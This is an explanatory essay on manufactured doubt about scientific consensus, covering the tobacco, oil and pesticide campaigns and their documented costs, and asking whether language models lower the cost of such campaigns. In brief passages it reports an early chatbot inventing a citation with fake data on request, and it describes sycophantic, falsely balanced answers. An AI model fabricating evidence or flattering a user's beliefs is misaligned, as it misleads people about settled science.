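# AI systems as tools for manufacturing doubt about scientific consensus

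## What manufactured doubt is and where language models come in

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an interested party to make a scientific finding look less certain than the evidence makes it. In December 1953, as evidence tying cigarettes to lung cancer mounted, the heads of the major American tobacco companies met and agreed on a common strategy. For decades afterwards, as the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) recounts, the companies denied that their products were harmful, attacked the studies that showed it and paid for research meant to draw attention away from cigarettes. Producers of fossil fuels and pesticides later followed much the same pattern. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the arguments for such campaigns, run analyses that seem to support them and answer the public's questions about science.

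### Scientific consensus and the case of smoking

A scientific consensus is a conclusion that nearly all relevant experts accept because independent lines of evidence support it. The evidence matters because experts can also agree for poor reasons. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller describes a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own.

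A consensus does not have to be unanimous. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but Miller still counts the question as one of consensus. Opponents of a finding often point to such holdouts, which is one reason Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal *Science*, proposed in 2025 that policymakers speak of "convergence of evidence" instead. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, doubts that a new name will help. Researchers in one field tend to share teachers, funders and reviewers, which may partly explain why their results agree. This is a fair objection, and it means that the strength of converging evidence depends largely on how independent the results are.

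In the smoking case there were different kinds of evidence. In 1950 researchers published five case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. According to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, the main British study, analysed with later methods, would have put a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 14 times that of someone who had never smoked, and the main American one at nearly 7 times. Case-control studies can go wrong if patients misremember what they smoked. Cohort studies avoid that problem by recording people's habits first and then tracking who falls ill. An early one, by the American Cancer Society, found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers. Condensed cigarette smoke also caused tumours in mice, and chemists found known carcinogens in it. It is hard to think of one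 error that would produce all these results.

In 1964 an expert committee reporting to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006) reviewed the committee's evidence in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. All 24 case-control studies and all seven cohort studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and in the pooled cohorts smokers died of the disease at almost 11 times the rate of nonsmokers. The evidence still had gaps, including the failure of experimenters to produce lung tumours by applying smoke or its condensate to animals' lungs and airways, except possibly in dogs. The question was nonetheless settled in the sense that a consensus existed.

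The same committee, using the same criteria, declined to call smoking a cause of bladder cancer. The pooled ratio was only 1.9, and just two of the four case-control studies found that risk rose with the amount smoked. The question was open, meaning that informed experts still disagreed about it, and a second panel left it open in 1982. Later research established the link. A single topic can therefore include both settled and open questions, and further research can settle the open ones.

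Public opinion moved more slowly than the science. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83% of Americans had heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed it. Two years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, a third of respondents to a Harris poll still said that science had not determined the relation between smoking and lung cancer. The Surgeon General says the industry's campaign may be at least partly responsible for this uncertainty. Smokers also had their own reasons for not wanting to believe that cigarettes cause cancer.

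The campaign reached the public partly through false balance, which presents a settled conclusion and its rejection as if they had comparable support. Oreskes and Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), describe how the industry persuaded the mass media that responsible journalists owed readers both sides of a "debate" that the industry itself had created. Such an article can mislead through the proportion it gives each side, even if every sentence is true. The damage may also spread beyond the topic. *The Policy Dystopia Model* suggests that uncritical reports of tobacco "controversies" led some readers to conclude that a study can be found for any position.

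A weight-of-evidence answer instead reports the dissent along with how much evidence and expert support each side has. For lung cancer in 1964, such an answer would have mentioned both the failed animal experiments and the 31 human studies that agreed.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the herbicide atrazine, and a group of scientists around a think tank that played down climate change. It identified 28 tactics and defined manufactured doubt as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. A company can misrepresent facts without stating anything false. It may publicise only the genuine, independent findings that suit it (selective sharing), or fund studies and publish only those with convenient results (biased production).

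Honest people also use many of these tactics. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that sincere advocates exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences, so a single tactic is weak evidence of manufactured doubt.

Some doubt about the harms of smoking was honest. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who ran the main British study, were smokers and expected to find that road tar and car exhaust caused lung cancer. Evarts Graham, the surgeon behind the main American study, smoked heavily and at first saw no need to investigate smoking. According to Thun, all three began unconvinced and were persuaded by their data.

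Three things help distinguish this kind of dissent from manufactured dissent: who pays for it, whether anyone withholds unfavourable results, and whether the aim is to find an answer or to delay a decision.

Payment is usually the easiest sign to check, but it is weak evidence alone. Companies fund sound research too. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, notes that even Naomi Oreskes, a leading critic of industry campaigns, accepts that industry-funded research can be valuable when scientists disclose the funding and submit to ordinary scrutiny. Some very harmful dissent also works against the industry concerned. Denial that HIV causes AIDS ran counter to drug companies' interests but still became a basis for health policy in South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki.

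Withheld results are a stronger sign. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that over about fifty years various tobacco companies had suppressed, concealed and ended research and had destroyed documents, to protect themselves from lawsuits and avoid regulation. The blog post *dojs rico win against tobacco* (2009) quotes the finding. Sometimes researchers avoid recording an unwelcome result, so there is no document to hide. Miller describes an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds and saw nearly all of them die after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and pronounced the corn safe.

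Of the marks of manufactured doubt, the aim is the hardest to establish from outside, and the best evidence for it tends to come from internal papers. In a 1972 memo quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the tobacco industry's lobbying body, wrote of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". This kind of doubt doesn't require a rival explanation, because delay is enough. A commentary in Project Syndicate describes "product defense" experts who will often accept that a chemical may cause a disease but call the evidence inconclusive, which can put off the cost of protecting people for years. Leading epidemiologists had already objected to such reasoning in 1959, writing in a passage quoted by Parascandola and colleagues that a rule against judging anything until the last piece of evidence is in "would be a novel one for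 science".

All three marks concern conduct because sincere and manufactured doubt often rely on similar arguments. In the 1950s, some scientists sincerely believed that statistics could not prove causation without a randomised trial or a known biological mechanism. The tobacco companies took up the same argument and used it for decades.

R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, is a hard case. He proposed that genes might predispose people to smoke, and that this could explain the link with cancer. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes an account that attributes his persistence to a deep interest in genetics, a suspicion of case-control studies, about which he knew little, and the attention his lectures brought him in retirement. Fisher was also a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers, but he seems to have believed what he said, and he offered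 a real alternative that other scientists could examine. A company that kept circulating the idea after the evidence had gone against it would be doing something different from what Fisher did.

Philosophers disagree about how much motives matter. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, set out to distinguish dissent that helps science from dissent that impedes it. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* objects that outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for the harmful kind, and that the harm depends on skewed science together with effective publicity. That is probably right about harm, but the three marks are for the narrower question of whether someone is running a campaign. They cannot show that a claim is false, so its critics still need evidence against it.

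### Language models and the three roles they can play

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. A persona is an instruction that gives the model a role or a prior belief before it starts a task, for example that it is a toxicologist with a low opinion of animal studies. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as code and search. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its responses towards what the user seems to believe or want.

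The most obvious role for a model in manufactured doubt is to produce material for a campaign, such as articles, letters to regulators or analyses of data. Analyses deserve particular attention because an agent can quickly work through many analysis paths. An analysis path is the chain of choices about data, variables and statistics that leads from a dataset to a reported result, and different defensible choices can give different results.

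A model can also persuade people in conversation. Unlike a pamphlet, it can respond to the particular objection a person has just raised.

Both roles require a person or company that acts with intent, either by commissioning the material or by writing the system prompt. The three marks apply to that person or company just as they did to the tobacco firms. They are hard to apply from inside a chat, though, because a student preparing for a debate and a public relations firm may type the same request.

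Answering ordinary questions is different, because a chatbot can make a settled matter look open without anyone intending it. Suppose someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer and gets one paragraph for and one against, equally long and equally confident. The cause might be old industry material in the training text or training that rewards a neutral tone, and sycophancy could make things worse if the user is a smoker hoping for good news. Goldberg and Vandenberg draw a comparable distinction between people who manufacture doubt and those, such as journalists and bloggers, who pass it on, sometimes unknowingly.

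Two writers on science denial reported in The Conversation that an early version of ChatGPT invented a citation with fake data when they asked it for vaccine disinformation. It also gave conflicting answers, without being asked to, when they repeated the same question several times. Models have changed a great deal since then, and the example shows only that producing disinformation on request and giving inconsistent answers are separate problems.

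The three marks don't help with an unprompted bad answer, since there is no sponsor to name and no hidden study to find. A critic has to compare the answer with the evidence. This comparison can also show that an answer is too confident. For example, a confident statement in 1964 that smoking causes bladder cancer would have gone beyond the evidence at the time, even though it later proved correct.

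### Two disputes

People disagree about whether AI makes doubt campaigns more effective. Goldberg and Vandenberg call financial power an essential component of manufactured doubt, because experts, ghostwriters, conferences and public relations firms all cost money. If money limits campaigns, tools that do part of the work very cheaply should allow more of them, including by groups that could never have afforded one. Sceptics reply that the tobacco and oil companies already had plenty of money. In their view, respected names and the attention of editors and officials were scarce, and a large supply of cheap text does not obviously provide either.

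The other dispute is about what a model should do when a user asks for a "balanced" account of settled science. Users may have good reasons to ask, such as wanting to understand a relative who rejects vaccines, and it is reasonable to be uneasy about a few AI companies deciding which questions are settled. But an account of smoking and lung cancer that gave both sides equal space would give the user the kind of coverage the tobacco industry once sought from newspapers. An answer that presents each position according to the weight of evidence avoids that, though it may not be what the user asked for, and somebody still has to judge the evidence.

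## What the tobacco, fossil fuel and pesticide campaigns did, and what they spent

The tobacco campaign is the best documented, because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers and to account in court for their research spending. The fossil fuel record includes leaked plans and funding estimates, but few invoices. The pesticide record consists mostly of emails, in which money comes up only occasionally. The companies dispute what many of these documents mean, and some of their objections are good.

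### Tobacco

In December 1953, tobacco company heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and took advice from John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, that supporting science would be better than shunning it. Research money could strengthen the position of scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, and the controversy would then seem to come from within science.

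In January 1954, tobacco companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It appeared in the Indianapolis News and more than 300 other daily newspapers, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Universities and Tobacco*. The companies promised to fund research into every aspect of tobacco and health, under a respected scientist and an advisory board with no stake in the industry. To do this, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

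The best figures for the Council for Tobacco Research's spending come from the tobacco companies. The US government sued them for racketeering in 1999, and the figures appear in a brief they filed after the trial, which the US Department of Justice has published. By their count, the council gave over $300 million between 1954 and 1999, in 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists. The grants led to at least 6,400 scientific publications.

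That works out at about $225,000 per grant and $47,000 per publication. Both figures are rough because they ignore inflation, and a dollar in 1954 bought about as much as six did in 1999. Papers also tend to have several funders, so the council probably did not pay the full cost of each one. The grants averaged less than $7 million a year over 45 years, a small sum for an industry that sold hundreds of billions of cigarettes annually.

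Much of the research was ordinary biomedical science, so $47,000 was not the price of a paper that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. The companies pointed out in their brief that the advisory board chose the projects, that some grantees reported links between smoking and disease, and that the Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 government document on tobacco regulation cited the council's research hundreds of times. They also emphasized testimony from Allan Brandt, the government's own historian. By their account, he accepted under cross-examination that the key agreement in 1953 had been to do good, independent science.

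Sound research could still be useful to the companies. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* lists heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors among the committee's interests. A cancer researcher could reasonably study any of these without studying smoking. The companies also publicised how much they were spending. If so much money had produced no conclusive evidence against cigarettes, readers might well infer that there was none to find.

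The grants also brought the industry prestige. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* recounts that the council boasted of having supported the work of Baruj Benacerraf, who won a Nobel prize for immunology. By the mid-1990s some medical editors saw this prestige as the main problem. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* quotes an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association that urged medical schools and researchers to refuse tobacco money, to avoid giving the companies "an appearance of credibility". Two journals of the American Lung Association stopped accepting industry-funded papers.

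From 1966 to 1990 the council ran a smaller programme of "Special Projects", which the companies funded for use in lawsuits and regulatory disputes. The advisory board had no say in them. In their brief, the companies called the work legitimate. They said they had asked recipients to write "Special Project" in their acknowledgements to prevent confusion with the independent grants, but few readers of a medical journal would have guessed that the phrase meant research for litigation.

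It is harder to say whether the companies interfered with unwelcome results. The council paid a firm called Microbiological Associates to run large experiments in which animals inhaled smoke. In 1979 Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris, complained in a memo that this work seemed mainly intended to prove that smoking causes cancer. The next year the advisory board turned down a third long-term study. The government argued that the companies had cut off promising research. The companies replied that nothing showed the board had seen Osdene's memo, that the first study had produced no lung cancer, and that the second was not going much better. They added that the council later paid the scientists for the time they spent writing an article that called smoke weakly carcinogenic in the lungs of mice. This defence is reasonable, although it comes from the defendants' lawyers.

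Other payments were for particular reports or testimony. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes the tobacco industry's dealings with J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor. An internal Philip Morris memo includes a request for $6,000 for a 25-to-50-page report in which Boddewyn would, among other things, rebut the claim that Marlboro marketing was aimed at children. Boddewyn agreed to testify before a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus travel. In 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, paid the scientist Gio Gori $30,077 to write one paper on tobacco smoke, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto’s Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media*.

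The companies also paid heavily for groups that appeared to speak for ordinary smokers. The National Smokers Alliance, which fought smoking bans, called itself a grass-roots organisation with more than three million members. In its 1996 fiscal year it took in more than $9 million, of which $74,000 came from members' dues.

Tobacco executives were fairly open in their internal papers about the purpose of such work. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that "Doubt is our product" and that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Fred Panzer's 1972 memo on creating doubt is in some ways more revealing, because he was looking back. In the passage that SourceWatch reproduces from the court's opinion, Panzer told the president of the Tobacco Institute that the industry had relied on a single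 "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. This is hard to reconcile with the companies' later claim that they had only been funding independent science.

Judge Gladys Kessler did not accept that claim. Her 1,682-page ruling in 2006 on the companies' suppressed research held them liable for racketeering, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The association had joined the case on the government's side. Kessler also thought the companies were likely to break the racketeering law again, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. An appeals court upheld the findings in part, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side. After years of further argument, the companies had to run corrective statements in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018.

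By then the council no longer existed. A 1998 legal settlement had required the industry to dissolve it and the Tobacco Institute, and Kessler's ruling barred the American companies from rebuilding either, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains.

### Fossil fuels

ExxonMobil's own forecasts are the clearest evidence of what an oil company knew about global warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every known projection that the company's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with later temperatures. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and government researchers at the time.

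ExxonMobil replied that those who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company's scientists did publish some of these projections in journals, so not all of them were secret. The stronger charge is that its managers said one thing in public while relying on another in private. Kuh (2026), in *Law and Climate Disinformation*, cites a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that Exxon used climate projections to plan Arctic drilling while it stressed uncertainty to the public.

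In April 1998 the New York Times reported that a group of industry and think-tank representatives had drafted a plan at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The group wanted to weaken support for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. It would consider the plan a success when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become conventional wisdom. The plan included recruiting and training five independent scientists for media work, preferably people who had not been prominent in the climate debate.

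The draft proposed spending $600,000 on the media programme, not counting advertisements, and $300,000 on outreach to officials and schools. The largest item was $5 million over at least two years for a "data center" that would supply politicians, journalists and others with scientific material. The planners hoped to raise these sums, so the figures show what they thought such a campaign should cost, not what anyone paid.

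The most frequently quoted spending figure comes from *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), in which the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change or disputed the science. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That is an upper limit on what they spent on climate, and possibly a very high one, because many were large conservative think tanks that also worked on taxes, health care and other matters, and Brulle could not tell how much of their money went to climate. Some press reports misreported the study as showing that nearly a billion dollars a year went to climate denial. Most of the money could not be traced to oil companies. Brulle traced $558 million in foundation grants over the period, but the original source of a growing share was hidden because donors gave through intermediary funds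 that did not name them.

Payments to individual scientists are easier to document. Kuh describes a small group of "contrarian" researchers who received millions of dollars in support and far more publicity than their numbers warranted. The best known is Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who attributed much of recent warming to the sun. In 2015 the New York Times reported that Soon had accepted more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over the previous decade and had not disclosed this in most of the papers concerned. In reports to funders, Soon described papers as "deliverables". Soon denied that money had ever motivated the research. Soon may well have believed the solar theory, but readers needed to know who had paid for the papers.

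Politicians also made use of the doubt that industry had first paid for. Kuh quotes a memorandum in which the Republican strategist Frank Luntz warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to think that scientists had settled the matter. Luntz advised candidates to keep the lack of certainty at the centre of the debate.

No case against the oil companies has yet produced a ruling like the 2006 one against the tobacco companies. New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 over what it had told investors about the future cost of climate rules, and lost. Kuh counts at least eighteen lawsuits filed by states, cities and other plaintiffs by 2026, most of them in state courts. Many seek compensation for climate damage and rely heavily on the claim that the companies misled the public. In January 2026 Michigan instead accused BP and others of breaking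 antitrust law. Its lawyers allege that as public understanding grew, the companies went from denying the science to advertising themselves as part of the solution.

The companies may be able to argue that the US Constitution protects what they said about climate science as free speech. Kuh, who sits on the board of a fund that defends climate scientists in court, thinks some companies clearly promoted falsehoods. But Kuh accepts that each company's part and motives are debatable, and that nobody can know what American climate policy would have looked like without the campaign.

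### Pesticides: glyphosate and atrazine

In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a long review of the safety of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its three authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, were scientists from outside Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under present and expected conditions of use.

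In 2017 a lawsuit made public Monsanto's emails about the paper. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes one from May 2000, in which Lisa Drake of the company's government affairs staff thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors. Drake expected the review to become the standard reference on glyphosate. Monsanto planned to use it to defend Roundup around the world and to distinguish itself from makers of generic versions.

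In 2015, Monsanto was expecting the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, to classify glyphosate as a possible or probable carcinogen, and it wanted papers that would counter this. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) prints an email from that year in which the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested a "less expensive/more palatable" approach. Outside experts would handle only the contentious parts. Monsanto staff would ghostwrite other sections, and outside scientists could "edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens reminded colleagues that they had handled the 2000 review in the same way.

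Krimsky and Gillam found other examples. In 2015 David Saltmiras, a Monsanto toxicologist, reported having ghostwritten a cancer review whose first author was the German toxicologist Helmut Greim. In a 2016 special journal issue, the authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed their manuscripts, although Heydens had edited a draft. Monsanto also signed a consulting agreement, at $400 an hour, with the editor of another journal, Food and Chemical Toxicology. The following year that editor retracted a study that had reported harm to rats from Roundup. Many academic scientists had criticised the study, so the retraction does not prove that the money was decisive, but the editor did not disclose the agreement. Gillam worked for U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against the industry, but the emails are court documents that anyone can check.

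The 2000 review became one of the most influential papers on glyphosate. Counts of its citations range from 614, in the Web of Science database, to 1,311, probably because some databases cover more publications. Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes studied those citations and reported in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the review ranked in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations, and that most papers citing it did not mention the doubts about who wrote it. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand kept citing it without caveats after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it, partly on the grounds that no journal had retracted the paper.

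Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint to reach the editor's desk (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). But critics had written to the publisher, Elsevier, in 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal, including specific worries about Monsanto, according to an AFP story on TerraDaily. Van den Berg retracted the review in late November 2025, mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being listed as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies, though other studies existed.

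Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" (quoted in Undark, 2026) and that the acknowledgements disclosed it properly. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions and named several key personnel. But an acknowledgement of "scientific support" gives readers little reason to suspect that the company drafted the text.

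A group of 66 scientists offered a more substantial defence. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the editor found no scientific error in the review. The group says that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have seen them, and that the review disclosed this. Later panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. The group also objects that a foundation with links to litigation against industry paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research. Kaurov has declared that funding. The 66 scientists have interests of their own. They include people from the chemical company Dow and from consulting firms, as well as Greim, whose 2015 review Saltmiras claimed to have ghostwritten.

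The point about access to the missing studies weakens the charge that the paper left out inconvenient evidence, but it has no bearing on who wrote the paper. If Monsanto's staff drafted it, readers were misled about its independence even if every figure in it was right. Whether glyphosate causes cancer is a separate question, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency and most regulators disagree on it.

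The review's influence on regulators is also uncertain. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a 2016 assessment but told The New Lede that it had never relied on the article for its conclusions. In the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist at the University of Auckland, welcomed the retraction but thought the paper had little effect on current decisions. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, said there that a review so many scientists had read over 25 years had probably influenced decisions about the risk. Both may be right, since a paper can shape people's assumptions for years before a regulator examines the original studies.

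By June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating two more papers over alleged ghostwriting, the 2015 review by Greim and colleagues and a 2013 one by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland told Retraction Watch that nobody had ghostwritten the 2013 paper (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026). Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and noted that the 2015 review listed Saltmiras as an author and Monsanto employee. That disclosure makes the case against the 2015 review weaker than the one against the 2000 review, whose readers saw only the names of outside scientists.

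Syngenta's campaign over the herbicide atrazine concentrated on one critic, Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hayes had studied atrazine for the company's consultants before falling out with them. In 2002 he reported that low doses disrupted the sexual development of frogs. A lawsuit by Midwestern water suppliers later forced Syngenta to release internal papers, which Rachel Aviv drew on in her New Yorker article *A Valuable Reputation* (2014). The company's public relations staff had listed discrediting Hayes as a goal and discussed looking into his private life.

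According to Aviv, Syngenta also paid Don Coursey, an economist at the University of Chicago, $500 an hour to study how a ban on atrazine would affect the economy. The company supplied data and edited the paper. Coursey disclosed the funding, so this was less deceptive than a ghostwritten review. Syngenta said that other laboratories had failed to reproduce Hayes's findings, and in 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency, relying heavily on experiments that Syngenta had funded, concluded that atrazine did not harm the sexual development of frogs. In 2012 the company settled with the water suppliers for $105 million without admitting liability.

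### What the campaigns had to buy

All these campaigns needed studies to cite, credentialed people to sign or present them, writers, a way to reach the public and officials, and an appearance of independence. The documents show what some of these cost.

| Input | Documented cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | Over $300 million in tobacco council grants, 1954–1999 | Special Projects and the companies' own laboratories |
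| Credentialed names | $6,000 for a report, $10,000 for testimony, $30,077 for a paper, $400 to $500 an hour for consulting | Research grants to the same people, and any undisclosed payments |
| Writing | Seven Monsanto employees over three years | Their salaries, and how much of their time it took |
| Distribution | $600,000 for a media programme in the 1998 oil industry draft | Advertising; the authors only proposed this sum |
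| Apparent independence | Over $9 million in one year's income for the National Smokers Alliance | How much of it the group spent on disputing science |

Over its life, the tobacco campaign spent more on studies than on any other documented expense. Studies were probably a large expense for pesticide makers too. The 2000 glyphosate review relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies, and experiments that follow animals for most of their lives are expensive. But companies have to test pesticides to get them approved, so a campaign can use studies that the company would have paid for anyway.

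The climate campaign may have spent more on organisations than on research. Brulle's figure of $900 million a year is too high to use as an estimate, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the tobacco council's yearly grants. The National Smokers Alliance also took in more in 1996 than the tobacco council gave out in an average year, although inflation accounts for part of the difference. Such organisations provide both distribution and apparent independence, so it is hard to price either separately.

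The appearance of independence was the hardest of these things to buy, because it disappears once people know somebody paid for it. The tobacco companies gave their council an outside advisory board, and Monsanto left its employees' names off the review. Monsanto also set up front groups to repeat its case against the cancer agency, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Spinning Science and Silencing Scientists* (2018). Such arrangements can be cheap to set up but expensive once exposed, and Monsanto's emails about ghostwriting later came up in jury trials that ended in billions of dollars of damages.

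Individual experts cost surprisingly little to hire. A company could buy a professor's report for a few thousand dollars and an editor's advice for a few hundred dollars an hour. These fees may understate the full cost, because a scientist with a good reputation is more likely to work with a company after years of grants, conferences and acquaintance. In the email, Drake counted "relationship building" as part of the three years' work on the glyphosate review.

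Writing was probably the cheapest input. Even so, if each of the seven employees whom Drake thanked gave a third of their time, the review, including data gathering, took seven years of skilled labour. A language model could now do much of the drafting. When Heydens looked for savings in 2015, the plan was to have staff write more and pay outside experts to write less, but Monsanto still needed the experts' signatures.

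## Does cost limit a doubt campaign? Two views and three formal models

A language model makes drafting cheaper, but whether that makes a doubt campaign more effective depends on what limited earlier campaigns. On the cost view, the limit was money. On the demand view, campaigns lacked attention, trust and people who wanted to hear the message, and cheaper text provides none of these.

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of doubt campaigns, and three of them deal directly with what a campaign has to pay for. These models help show which costs matter and to whom, though they were not designed with AI in mind.

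### The case for the cost view

When something becomes cheaper, existing buyers usually buy more of it and new buyers appear. The tobacco companies could pay for 45 years of research grants, but a small trade association fighting one local rule probably could not have paid for a single grant. Even Monsanto had to ration its efforts, because its staff spent three years on one review of glyphosate. If drafting costs almost nothing, a company can answer every unfavourable paper within days, in every country where a regulator might read it.

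Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reject this worry in *Misinformation reloaded*, but they explain that people who hold it expect generative AI to produce more misinformation, of higher quality and tailored to each reader. For doubt about science, quality may matter most. Simon and colleagues accept that a professional tone and scientific-looking references can make an online source more credible. Until recently, only someone who knew toxicology could write a convincing imitation of a toxicology review.

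A doubt campaign can also aim at the officials writing a rule, so it may not need a large audience. In the United States, the law guarantees these officials' attention. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2016) point out in *Merchants of Doubt*, a paper that shares its title with Oreskes and Conway's book, that an agency has to publish its proposal, let interested parties comment and reply in detail to every substantive comment. In their analysis of lobbying, making any policy has a fixed cost, and a policy maker does nothing if that cost exceeds the expected benefit.

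Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon treat the fixed cost as given. But a company might raise that cost by using a language model to submit hundreds of distinct, technically competent objections, which could delay a rule without persuading anyone. Agencies can also use language models to sort comments and draft replies, so the burden may not grow in proportion to the number of objections.

### The case for the demand view

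Simon and colleagues argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads, mostly free of charge, yet the average user sees very little. A small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. They have no special access to misinformation, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. A larger supply would matter only if people were looking for misinformation and failing to find it, and Simon and colleagues see no sign of that.

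AI does not give people more time to read. A campaign still has to put its material in front of them, and Simon and colleagues think that this, rather than writing, is the expensive part. They add that honest publishers can use the same tools. People see so much more reliable material than misleading material that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable information.

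Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they conclude that AI had much less effect than many people had predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. They stress that most political persuasion achieves little. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If well-funded professionals can barely influence voters, producing more articles seems unlikely to do so.

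This is good evidence about elections, but manufacturing doubt is a different task. Voters often have party loyalties that go back to their youth, while few people have any prior attachment to atrazine. A candidate has to win votes, whereas a company facing regulation only needs people to remain unsure. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. They take this as a sign that persuasion is hard, but the excess scepticism would help a company that wants the public to doubt a true finding.

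Simon and colleagues also find it reassuring that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, but the tobacco industry placed its message in such outlets. Part of their argument about reach is also out of date. In 2023 they set aside, as entirely speculative, the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then misinform them. Many people now use chatbots to look things up. Someone who asks one about a weedkiller is already interested in the subject, so a company that could influence the answer would not have to spend money to get their attention.

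### What a propagandist can do with honest studies

Research was the largest documented expense of the tobacco campaign, which seems to support the cost view. But a propagandist may not need to pay for research. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) explored this possibility in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, using a computer simulation of the tobacco industry's strategy.

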